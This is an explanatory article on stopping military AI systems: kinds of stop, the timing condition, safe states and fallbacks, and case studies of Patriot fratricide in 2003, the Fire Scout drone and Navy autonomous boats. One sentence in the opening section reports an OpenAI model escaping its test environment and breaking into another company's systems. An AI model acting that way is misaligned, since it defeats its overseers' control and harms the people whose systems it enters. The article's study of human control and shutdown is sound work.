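# Halting, suspending and rolling back military AI systems in service

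## What it means to stop a military AI system

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence in weapons that pick out and attack targets, drones and unmanned boats, networks that carry orders and reports, and software that recommends targets or plans to staff officers. Any of these can fail in service because of faulty code, enemy jamming or hacking, or conditions that nobody tested. Someone then has to stop the system while the operation it supports goes on. Many of the published rules for doing this come from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which issued its first safety principles for unmanned systems in 2007 and its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012.

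Public debate mostly uses one term for all this, "kill switch", and people mean very different things by it. In July 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems. As DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains, the act would give the government the legal power to order a company to shut a model down, and the company would then disable or throttle the processes that run it. In the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), by contrast, a kill switch is a control that the operator uses to end one vehicle's mission. Engineers are supposed to keep it separate from the AI software so that a fault in that software cannot block it.

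### Six acts under one name

The narrowest way to stop a military AI system is to abort a single engagement (one attack on one target) or a single mission. The system stays on and may take up the next target seconds later. The operator usually gives the order, but sometimes the weapon itself must act. The Department of Defense's current directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to break off an engagement or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commander intended.

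Deactivating goes further than this, because the operator turns off a function or the whole system while it is in use. The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, so a crew might turn off automatic fire but keep the radar on. Learning also counts as a function. Under the 2021 guide, a vehicle that can revise its own decision rules during a mission should let the operator disable that ability, and the vehicle should then continue with the rules it had at launch.

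A military can suspend a type of AI system by withdrawing permission to use it, without changing or removing the equipment. A malfunction in one copy can justify grounding them all, because copies of a program share its faults. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. Their onboard computers all shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line. Testers could easily have anticipated the crossing, but they had missed its effect on the software.

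It is less clear who may suspend a system than who may abort an attack. A commander can order subordinate units to stop using it. Software also needs an "authorisation to operate" before it may run on a US military network, and the official who grants this by formally accepting the software's security risks can later withdraw it. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers may be able to cut off access, a possibility that came up in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars companies from disabling models already deployed.

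The other three acts deal with the fault itself. Patching changes the faulty program, rolling back restores an earlier approved version, and withdrawing takes the system out of service for good. Civil rules make similar distinctions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, quotes the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which call for systems that can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". Patching does not itself stop a system, so the faulty version keeps running until the patch is ready unless somebody also suspends it.

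The times below are rough magnitudes and vary a good deal between systems. The "programme office" is the military office that buys and looks after a system.

| Act | Who can order it | How long it takes | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort an engagement or mission | Operator; the machine itself at a preset limit | Seconds | The system, ready for its next task |
| Deactivate a function | Operator, or a commander by order | Seconds to minutes | The system's other functions |
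| Suspend a type | Commander, authorising official or government; a supplier, where it controls access | Minutes from a central server; hours or days to reach scattered units | The installed equipment, unused |
| Patch | Programme office, often with the supplier writing the code | Days to months, much of it testing | The faulty version, unless suspended |
| Roll back | Programme office, or whoever runs the server | Minutes to hours on a server; longer for equipment in the field | The older version, with its older faults |
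| Withdraw for good | Armed service or government | Months or more if a replacement has to come first | Whatever replaces it, if anything |

### Why the kind of system matters

The Pentagon's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, sorts software largely by whether there is time to intervene. Smith (2012), a safety engineer, reproduces its five categories in the conference presentation *MIL-STD-882E*. "Autonomous" software controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of safe intervention before an accident. "Semi-autonomous" software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act, or shows the operator a warning that requires immediate action. A third category covers software that needs someone else to complete its commands and has redundant protection. "Influential" software only supplies information for decisions, and software in the last category has no bearing on safety.

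How a person stops a weapon depends largely on what the weapon does if the person does nothing. Scharre distinguishes three types. A semi-autonomous weapon halts after each task and waits for approval, so a person can stop it by withholding approval. An operator-supervised weapon continues until somebody intervenes. A fully autonomous weapon finishes before its operator can intervene. Scharre's example of this last type is the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area and homes in on radars.

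An unmanned vehicle poses another difficulty because it is moving, often out of sight, and receives commands over a radio link that distance or jamming can cut. Once the link is lost, operators can't send a stop command, and the vehicle follows instructions loaded in advance, known as its lost-link behaviour. If the vehicle carries weapons, its designers have to provide for a safe end to the attack as well as to the journey.

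Command networks carry positions, orders and sensor reports among many units at once. They have no single operator, and the harm they cause usually doesn't happen at one moment. A serious fault may be a security hole that an enemy has not yet found. Switching off the whole network from the centre can be technically easy but very damaging, because every unit loses its picture of the battle at the same time. It will often be better to close one application or shut out one group of users.

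Switching off advisory software does not withdraw the recommendations it has already made, so it may not be the easiest of the four to stop, even though it moves and fires nothing. If a targeting model turns out to be faulty, someone still has to trace the targets it has already put on a list. The "influential" category, where such software seems to belong, also assumes that a person really makes the decision. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Where officers approve recommendations faster than they can check them, the software has more control over the outcome than the label "influential" implies.

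### The timing condition

A stop prevents a given harm only if it is complete before the harm occurs. In symbols:

*T*(detect) + *T*(decide) + *T*(transmit) + *T*(effect) < *T*(harm)

*T*(harm) is the time from the start of the failure to the harm. The four terms on the left are the time until a person or monitoring program detects the failure; the time to understand it and choose a response; the time for the order to reach the system; and the time for the system to carry it out.

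Detection and decision are the hard parts for people. Scharre recounts the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots detected the fault quickly enough. Eleven seconds later they had correctly identified that they had no airspeed readings, and the aircraft was still flying normally. But they never understood what the aircraft was doing, and they misread its behaviour repeatedly until it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

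Missile defence leaves far less than eleven seconds. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defensive systems. That exemption is necessary because, on ARI's figures for Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, and for the Army's Patriot missile batteries, a supervisor has only a few seconds to intervene, so a five-second pause could use up the whole window. The proposal would therefore have the most effect where operators have the most time. It also protects only one of the four terms, and five seconds are of little use to an operator whose screen gives no sign that anything is wrong.

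Transmission takes almost no time for a crew beside its launcher. For a suspension, it is the time the order takes to reach the last unit, and for a vehicle that has lost its link, it is effectively infinite. The 2021 guide suggests that an abort command may need its own pathway, so that whatever disables the normal controls does not also disable the abort. The final term, *T*(effect), depends on physical limits and administrative procedure. A gun can cease fire at once, while a vehicle has to brake. A patch may need weeks of testing, so a fault that is already doing harm calls for suspension first and repair afterwards.

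If the sum on the left is too large, the operator has what Scharre calls "the illusion of control". He contrasts a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, where a distracted passenger with a steering wheel can do very little, with a slow car and an attentive driver, where the brake is useful. Even good supervisors may learn of a failure only from its first bad result. The condition has then already failed for that engagement, and stopping the system can protect only those who would have been harmed next.

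According to Scharre, the harm that a late stop allows depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the weapon engages targets, how much ammunition it carries, its range and how many identical weapons are in use. In a simple case, *N* weapons with the same fault can fire up to *N* × min(*rT*, *M*) wrong shots, where each weapon fires *r* shots a minute, the stop takes *T* minutes and each magazine holds *M* rounds. Twenty launchers that each fire four shots a minute and take two minutes to stop could fire 160 wrong shots, or fewer if they ran out of ammunition first.

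Designers can change either side of the inequality. To speed up detection and decision, they can hand both to a second program, simple enough to test thoroughly, that monitors the complex one and takes over with a preset manoeuvre when the complex one exceeds its permitted limits. The Department of Defense guide of 2021 counts this among its "deterministic checkpoints", points at which a person or a program can review the system's planned actions and intervene. Such a monitor is fast, but it catches only the kinds of misbehaviour its designers defined in advance. Designers can also lengthen *T*(harm), for instance by following the guide's rule that crews load and energise weapons as late as possible.

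### When "off" is the dangerous state

Stopping a system is often no safer than leaving it running, although the discussion so far has assumed that it is. What amounted to a complete shutdown, which nobody ordered, nearly destroyed the F-22s over the Pacific. Safety engineers therefore aim for a "safe state" rather than simply for "off". The 2021 guide defines a safe state as one whose risk is acceptable for what the system is doing and where. Its example is "weapons armed", which is unsafe in a depot but safe, "except to the enemy", while engaging a target. Fail-safe design builds on the same idea. Under the rules of DASA, Australia's defence aviation safety authority, a single failure in a safety-critical system must leave it in a state that does not endanger anyone, which for an aircraft in the air can hardly mean switching everything off.

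It is easy to choose the wrong safe state in advance. The 2021 guide describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat went into its preset safe state, which left it spinning in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have worked better. An aircraft with no return point in its navigation software will keep flying out of range if it loses its link.

The question is harder for weapons that defend people. Turning off a missile battery's automatic fire stops it from shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake, as Patriot batteries did in 2003, but may leave the troops under it with no other defense against an incoming missile. The Department of Defense directive allows for this, since its definition of failure makes clear that reducing the risk to acceptable levels does not mean never engaging targets. A commander who orders a halt is weighing two dangers,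 and the time before the enemy's missile lands is the counterpart of *T*(harm).

That is why a usable stop needs a fallback, which takes over the job or brings the machine to safety once the system is off. For a vehicle, it may be an alternative landing place. The 2021 guide recommends that operators be able to set one before or during the mission, because a target can be too far away for the vehicle to return home. For a missile battery, the fallback may be a crew that can run the engagement by hand or a neighbouring unit that can cover the gap. For a network or a planning tool, it is the older method, if staff still practise it. Without a fallback, the system can still be switched off, but a commander will be very reluctant to do so in the middle of a battle.

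### Coming back into service

The operator first has to know that the stop worked. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) called for feedback showing whether a command had reached the system and changed its condition as intended. Under the 2021 edition, people should assume an unmanned system is unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state.

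Restarting a system can also be dangerous. The 2021 guide gives the example of a drone that has energised its weapons and received a command to fire just before its link fails. When the link returns, it may be unclear whether the command still applies. The guide says the drone and its weapons should default to the planned or expected state, and it recommends limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid. Otherwise, an order given in one situation could take effect in another.

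A repaired system also needs testing before anyone relies on it. Under the directive, changes made after a weapon's first operational trials go through further testing to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features, and a substantially altered autonomous weapon may need fresh approval from senior officials. Similarly, under the 2021 guide, a machine may store behaviour it has learned in use, but if that behaviour affects safety, the machine may not act on it until someone has validated it. Testing takes time that a force at war may not have. The directive tries to address part of this problem by requiring senior officials to verify, before an autonomous weapon that needs their approval is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

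## Patriot missile batteries in 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot, a ground-based system for destroying aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. After the first shootdown, commanders restricted how the batteries could fire. The second shootdown seems to have happened because an officer lifted one of those restrictions without realising that the battery would then fire by itself.

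Patriot's computer applied criteria that programmers had written, so it was simpler than most of what armed forces now call AI. But it could select a target and fire at it without a human order, and its crews faced the same problem in supervising it as crews of AI systems do.

### Automatic fire and the human veto

A Patriot radar tracks an object, and the computer classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics. One of these is whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The crew, in a trailer, sees a symbol for the type of object. In semi-automatic or "manual" mode, the battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews can set the mode separately for each kind of threat and can abort the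 interceptor in flight in either mode.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the Army built in the early 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and much more crowded airspace, where misidentification is more likely. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, mainly objects that once the mode is on, operators have few points at which they can influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast and complicated for a person to direct step by step.

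### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and Dave Williams. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew, rather than the automatic mode, launched the missile in self-defence after querying the track and getting no IFF reply. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

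The board found that the computer would likely have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, but the Army had trained crews to engage early and trust the system. The board also criticised the classification criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power loss that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. Scharre's *Army of None* recounts that the officer in charge, a 22-year-old lieutenant, asked other units whether they could see the supposed missile. None could, but their radars might have been in the wrong place to detect it.

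US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command officials blamed the failed IFF equipment and reported that the crew had followed the rules. The difference matters to a commander deciding whether to halt other batteries, because a broken transponder affects one aircraft, while overly broad criteria are presumably in every battery running the same software.

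### How an order to get ready became an order to fire

The Army told the other batteries to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on "standby". In standby, the radar kept tracking but nothing could fire until someone returned the launchers to "operate". To fire at an anti-radiation missile, a crew therefore had to ready the launchers and then authorise the shot. But batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so against those the crew only had to ready the launchers.

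On 2 April, a battery near Karbala falsely displayed a ballistic missile heading for its position. An officer at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. Two interceptors launched at once. Their onboard seekers searched the area for a target and found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptors killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

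The crew had only "precious seconds" before the predicted impact, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for the Dallas television station CBS 11. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

This account of the launchers is probably right, though not all official statements agree with it. Thirteen years before Hawley published his version, Riggs's Army sources described the same mechanism, in which the order "cocked the gun" for an automated launch. But the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing Central Command's summary, reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The difference may only be in wording, since Hawley calls the order to ready the launchers "tantamount to an order to engage".

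A 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, is harder to reconcile with this account. It found that an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without checking the information independently, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Central Command's inquiry also found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the inquiry's public summary did not say which. Riggs learned that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the evidence that might settle the matter does not exist. Hawley's version deserves the most weight because he took part in the Army's own study of the shootdowns and can say which mode was on, what the order was and how the officer misunderstood it.

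If Hawley is right, the suspension had a design flaw, because anyone who readied a launcher, for whatever reason, also gave permission to fire. The battery would fire when the computer had classified a track as a ballistic missile, automatic mode was on, and a launcher was ready. Standby removed only the last condition. The Army could have avoided the flaw by switching to manual mode for ballistic missiles as well, so that an officer who readied the launchers would still have had to decide whether to fire. But that would have slowed the crews by seconds against a real missile, which is presumably why the Army did not do it.

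The restrictions also addressed only the fault that had just killed someone. In *Army of None*, Scharre writes that crews had no reason to suspect their ballistic-missile tracks, and calls the radar interference that probably caused the false one unexpected. But Riggs, who was embedded with the battalion before the invasion, reports that false missile tracks kept appearing on its screens in Kuwait. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and they said afterwards that they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also had false tracks, but according to an internal Army report, nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about them.

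There had also been warnings in a March 2000 exercise, when Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The people who had detected the problem could not suspend the system, so *T*(detect) for the force as a whole was weeks at least.

### Training, trust and vigilance

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success". It counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. It also described three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The military's encrypted identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone".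 The Army had also given Patriot a largely automatic operating protocol and trained its operators to trust the software. That would have suited heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while the Iraqis fired only nine missiles that Patriot had to stop.

Because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles, even a low error rate could make many missile symbols wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would produce about four false missile symbols alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third would be wrong. At one error in 1,000 sorties, more than four-fifths would be wrong, and a crew that believed every missile symbol would usually be firing at friendly aircraft.

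Hawley thinks the crews were poorly placed to notice. After the 1991 war, the Army cut both their training and the experience it required. Its own board of inquiry later criticised the remaining training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley doubts that better drills would have been enough, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. They grow complacent, lose practice, and are slow to understand what is happening when they suddenly have to intervene. The Army general who asked for Hawley's help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

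Much of this rests on Hawley's experience, supported by research on automation in aircraft and elsewhere. He had described the same dangers in a working paper in 1992, so his account is not just hindsight. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley makes the more modest claim that researchers can foresee the kinds of error crews will make, but not when or how often.

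The Tornado shootdown also shows that requiring human approval is not enough. A person had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and chose to, but the crew had no sign that the symbol might be wrong and their training gave them no reason to look for one. ARI's argument that a force has largely settled the conditions for meaningful oversight by the time it fields a system is only partly right here, because the Army could still have retrained its crews and narrowed the classification criteria before the war.

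### Whether to stop

After the second shootdown, commanders went much further and barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. The Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, also required crews to get its specific approval before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley says this requirement "took Patriot out of the fight", since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. No more Iraqi missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

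Whether it was only luck depends on how likely another attack was. A commander should stop a weapon if

*p*(wrong) × *H*(wrong) > *p*(attack) × *H*(undefended)

Here *p*(wrong) is the chance that the weapon, if left on, engages the wrong target over some period, and *H*(wrong) is the harm that would result. *p*(attack) is the chance of a real attack in the same period, and *H*(undefended) is the extra harm the attack would cause with the weapon off. The table gives an example for one hour of watch, using invented numbers and measuring harm in expected deaths.

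| Situation | Leaving it on | Turning it off | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy still firing missiles | 1/1,000 × 2 deaths = 0.002 | 1/500 × 50 deaths = 0.1 | Leave on |
| Most enemy launchers destroyed | 1/1,000 × 2 deaths = 0.002 | 1/100,000 × 50 deaths = 0.0005 | Turn off |
| Enemy still firing, but a new fault makes wrong shots 100 times likelier | 1/10 × 2 deaths = 0.2 | 1/500 × 50 deaths = 0.1 | Turn off |

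The right decision differs between the first and second rows even though the weapon is the same. With these figures, the commander should turn the battery off once the chance of an attack falls below 1 in 25,000 an hour. Deciding whether to stop therefore requires intelligence about the enemy as much as engineering advice about the fault.

The commander can usually also switch to manual mode. If crews firing manually could still stop four missiles in five, giving up automatic fire would lead to 10 deaths instead of 50. But manual mode would prevent only some of the wrong shots, and it would not have saved the Tornado.

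Harm is harder to quantify than the table suggests. The day after the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery and destroyed its radar. Trench Art quotes an F-16 pilot who was glad that nobody was hurt and that there was now "one radar they can't target us with". Friendly pilots may attack a battery they fear, and *H*(wrong) should include that risk.

The same incident suggests that holding fire against an anti-radiation missile may do less harm than holding fire against a ballistic one, because the F-16's missile hit the radar and left the crew unharmed. Brookings reports that Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses study, argues for this kind of "tactical patience," in which operators accept the risk to their equipment while they identify the incoming object. The argument is weaker when nearby troops depend on the radar for protection.

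### A crew with a few seconds

Someone must have time to make the comparison. In the F/A-18 case the crew had none before launch, because the order to ready the launchers also fired them. That left only the interceptors' flight time. Suppose the flight lasts ten seconds (these figures are invented too). An operator needs four seconds to open and read the speed data, and five to conclude that the symbol is false. The abort command takes one second to reach the interceptor, which takes another second to respond. The total is eleven seconds, so the abort comes too late. An operator who has seen false tracks in training might decide two seconds faster and abort in time, but one who has learned to trust every symbol probably wouldn't.

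An Army board of inquiry nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the officer in the command centre, because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptors after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command eventually decided not to discipline anyone.

A little more time seems to have saved White's wingman. Officers at another battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the second F-18's symbol change to that of a ballistic missile and were ordered to launch. They held fire after examining the flight data, which they had longer to do because they were further back, according to Riggs. The next day, the battery that had killed White displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. It had lost contact with its command centre and had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. As far as anyone knows, they were right, but if even one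 of the missiles had been real, their distrust could have led to the deaths of the people they were there to protect.

### The case for keeping automatic fire

Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board wanted the Army to give up automatic fire. The strongest reason to keep it is the saturation attack, in which an enemy launches more missiles at once than a crew can handle. If twelve missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs ten seconds to approve each shot (invented figures again), six get through, however skilled the crew. Hawley warns that operators can trust automation too little as well as too much, and that a crew that insists on checking everything could be overwhelmed in a large ballistic-missile attack. The Pentagon's later directive on autonomous weapons makes an exception for operator-supervised defences for much the same reason.

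The nine missiles of 2003 were not that kind of attack, so the record from Iraq gives little evidence of how well automatic mode would handle one. It does show the harm the mode can do when missiles are rare and friendly aircraft are numerous. The Defense Science Board expected later wars to be harder, because Patriot would have to engage missiles and aircraft at the same time. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot's main actions, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

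The Army made some of these changes. By December 2004 it had fitted satellite radios at battalion command centres and improved the classification software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). It also added a further check on decisions to engage and began teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure.

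Brookings reports that Army doctrine now lets crews engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but that crews typically use automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. This division gives crews speed where they most need it, but it relies on the computer classifying each object correctly. In 2003 the computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the target near Karbala as a ballistic missile.

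Training has changed less. Hawley found in 2017 that the Army had not made it much longer and still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In trials of new Patriot software, crews facing unscripted situations still made the kinds of mistakes that had killed the three airmen.

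## Unmanned aircraft and boats that stopped obeying commands

Patriot crews had very little time, but their orders reached the launchers. An order to an unmanned aircraft or boat may never arrive, and the behaviour programmed for a lost link can also be faulty. In 2010, a US Navy unmanned helicopter flew towards Washington after it lost its link and its programmed response failed. The Navy's autonomous boats failed in other ways in 2025, once because a boat received an unintended command.

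### The Fire Scout

Northrop Grumman's MQ-8B Fire Scout is an unmanned helicopter, nearly 24 feet long, that the US Navy wanted for reconnaissance from ships. On 2 August 2010, one of the six the Navy was testing took off from Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. Its operators lost contact after about 75 minutes, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The helicopter should then have returned to base by itself, but it flew 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that it was about 40 miles from the city.

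The operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at a nearby airfield. Security Magazine reports that they regained control after about half an hour. At that speed, the helicopter would have needed roughly another 50 minutes to reach the city, so the operators had far longer to act than a Patriot crew. The helicopter's transponder (the radio that identifies an aircraft to air-traffic control) had broadcast the code for lost communications.

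Even so, the Navy considered shooting it down, according to LexLeader's *Sea-Air-Space*. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a US fighter had already shot down a Reaper drone over Afghanistan because the drone had failed to follow its safety routine and was about to cross the border.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" for the Fire Scout's behaviour. The Register, citing Aviation Week, reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The software then dropped the routine, and the helicopter flew on. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

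Race conditions are easy to miss in testing. As an invented example, suppose the software is vulnerable for a tenth of a second each time operators send a command, and they send one every ten seconds. About one link failure in 100 would trigger the fault, so a tester who cut the link 20 times would have an 82% chance of never seeing it.

The Navy grounded all six helicopters, wrote a software fix and added operating restrictions. It hoped to fly again in early September, but according to FlightGlobal, flights resumed on 10 October, ten weeks after the incident. The Navy could wait because the aircraft were still in testing and no unit in combat depended on them.

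The link itself remained unreliable after the correction. In June 2011 the Pentagon's chief operational tester reported that a Fire Scout detachment on a frigate had completed only 29 of 58 missions, and largely blamed the communications link, according to Fox News. Breaking Defense (2011) reports that the Navy's programme manager and the admiral responsible for its drones rejected much of this criticism.

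### The boats of 2025

The Navy's boat tests were part of an effort to field autonomous vessels quickly. Companies such as BlackSea Technologies and Saronic built the boats, but the software that steered them sometimes came from another supplier. That made it harder to find faults and to determine who was responsible for them.

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 boats. Those running Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril, rejected their inputs and automatically went into idle. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post by Law in Action, reproduces the Wall Street Journal's account. More than a dozen boats stalled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Idling was presumably meant to be safe, but the drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them in at nine the next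 morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software's configuration immediately.

The following month, on 23 June, support boats were towing several of BlackSea's 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs) out of a harbour in California. The GARCs had their engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints Katrina Manson's account of the three-minute episode that followed, from her book *Project Maven*. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one GARC a message that released the lock on its autonomous mode. The software, from the defence company L3Harris, had to keep the GARC 80 metres from every other object, but the GARC was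 still tied to its towboat. It sped off, swerved back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. The GARC then turned back towards the overturned boat, but another captain steered his vessel into its path, and a third crew pulled the man out.

Nothing in this account suggests that the radio link had failed. But the captain, who could see the danger, had no way to take control of the GARC, and the operator who had sent the command was on the dock. In terms of the timing condition, the people in the water detected the failure at once but could not send a stop command.

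The organisers cut the test short and held a safety stand-down, a pause for everyone involved to review procedures. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command" and promised additional procedures. The boats also gained a prominent display of their current mode and a physical button that blocks such accidental commands. Both changes make an unintended start less likely, but neither seems to give a towboat captain a way to stop a boat that is already moving.

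In July another boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix its software, a GARC ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The stalled boat was apparently a Corsair, made by Saronic, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). An idle boat is safe only if the vehicles around it can avoid it, so an operator who stops one vehicle in a group may have to stop the others too.

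Reuters, which published video of the collision in August 2025, cites a person with direct knowledge who attributed both the June and July incidents to a combination of human error and software failures, including a failure of the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software to communicate properly. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The Pentagon did not explain why. L3Harris said it stood behind its product and that the operator who sent the June command was not its employee.

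The wider effort continued despite the pause. In July 2026 three Corsairs struck the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas, the first time US forces had used sea drones in combat, according to Naval Today's *US sea drones hit Iran's Bandar Abbas Naval Base* (2026). *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a GARC took part in the sinking of a retired warship later that month. The Navy ordered 30 larger unmanned vessels in September, and a defence bill before Congress has a section on such craft. The Navy had declined to discuss the 2025 accidents with Reuters, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it sent the boats to war because engineers had fixed them or because the need was urgent.

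### When the link goes silent

A vehicle usually detects a lost link with a timer. The control station sends regular messages, and each valid one resets the timer. If the timer runs out, the vehicle may try a backup radio and then start its lost-link routine. A short timer sets off the routine every time a hill blocks the signal, while a long one lets the vehicle travel further without control. For the routine itself, designers choose among four basic behaviours and often combine them, for example by having an aircraft circle for a few minutes before heading home.

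| Behaviour | Where it works best | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Aircraft with enough fuel and a clear route home | The route crosses other traffic, or navigation fails |
| Loiter | Short interruptions | Fuel runs out, or the enemy finds an easy target |
| Land or stop | Small drones near their operator; boats in open water | The vehicle blocks others, or the enemy captures it |
| Continue | Radio-silent missions; the last seconds of an attack | Nobody can call the mission off |

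The routine also needs a rule for commands that arrive late. The Fire Scout's software could have ignored ordinary commands once the routine began, until an operator restored the link and deliberately took control again. Designers have to make an exception for an order to stop, because a vehicle that ignored every late command would ignore that one too.

### Stops that do not depend on the main computer

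Even a well-designed routine fails if the computer running it has crashed. Aircraft on test ranges therefore often carry a flight termination system, which ends the flight by, for instance, cutting the fuel, releasing a parachute or firing an explosive charge. The system has its own receiver, antenna and battery. US ranges aim for a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. Demonstrating that by trials alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, so engineers rely heavily on duplicate parts and component tests.

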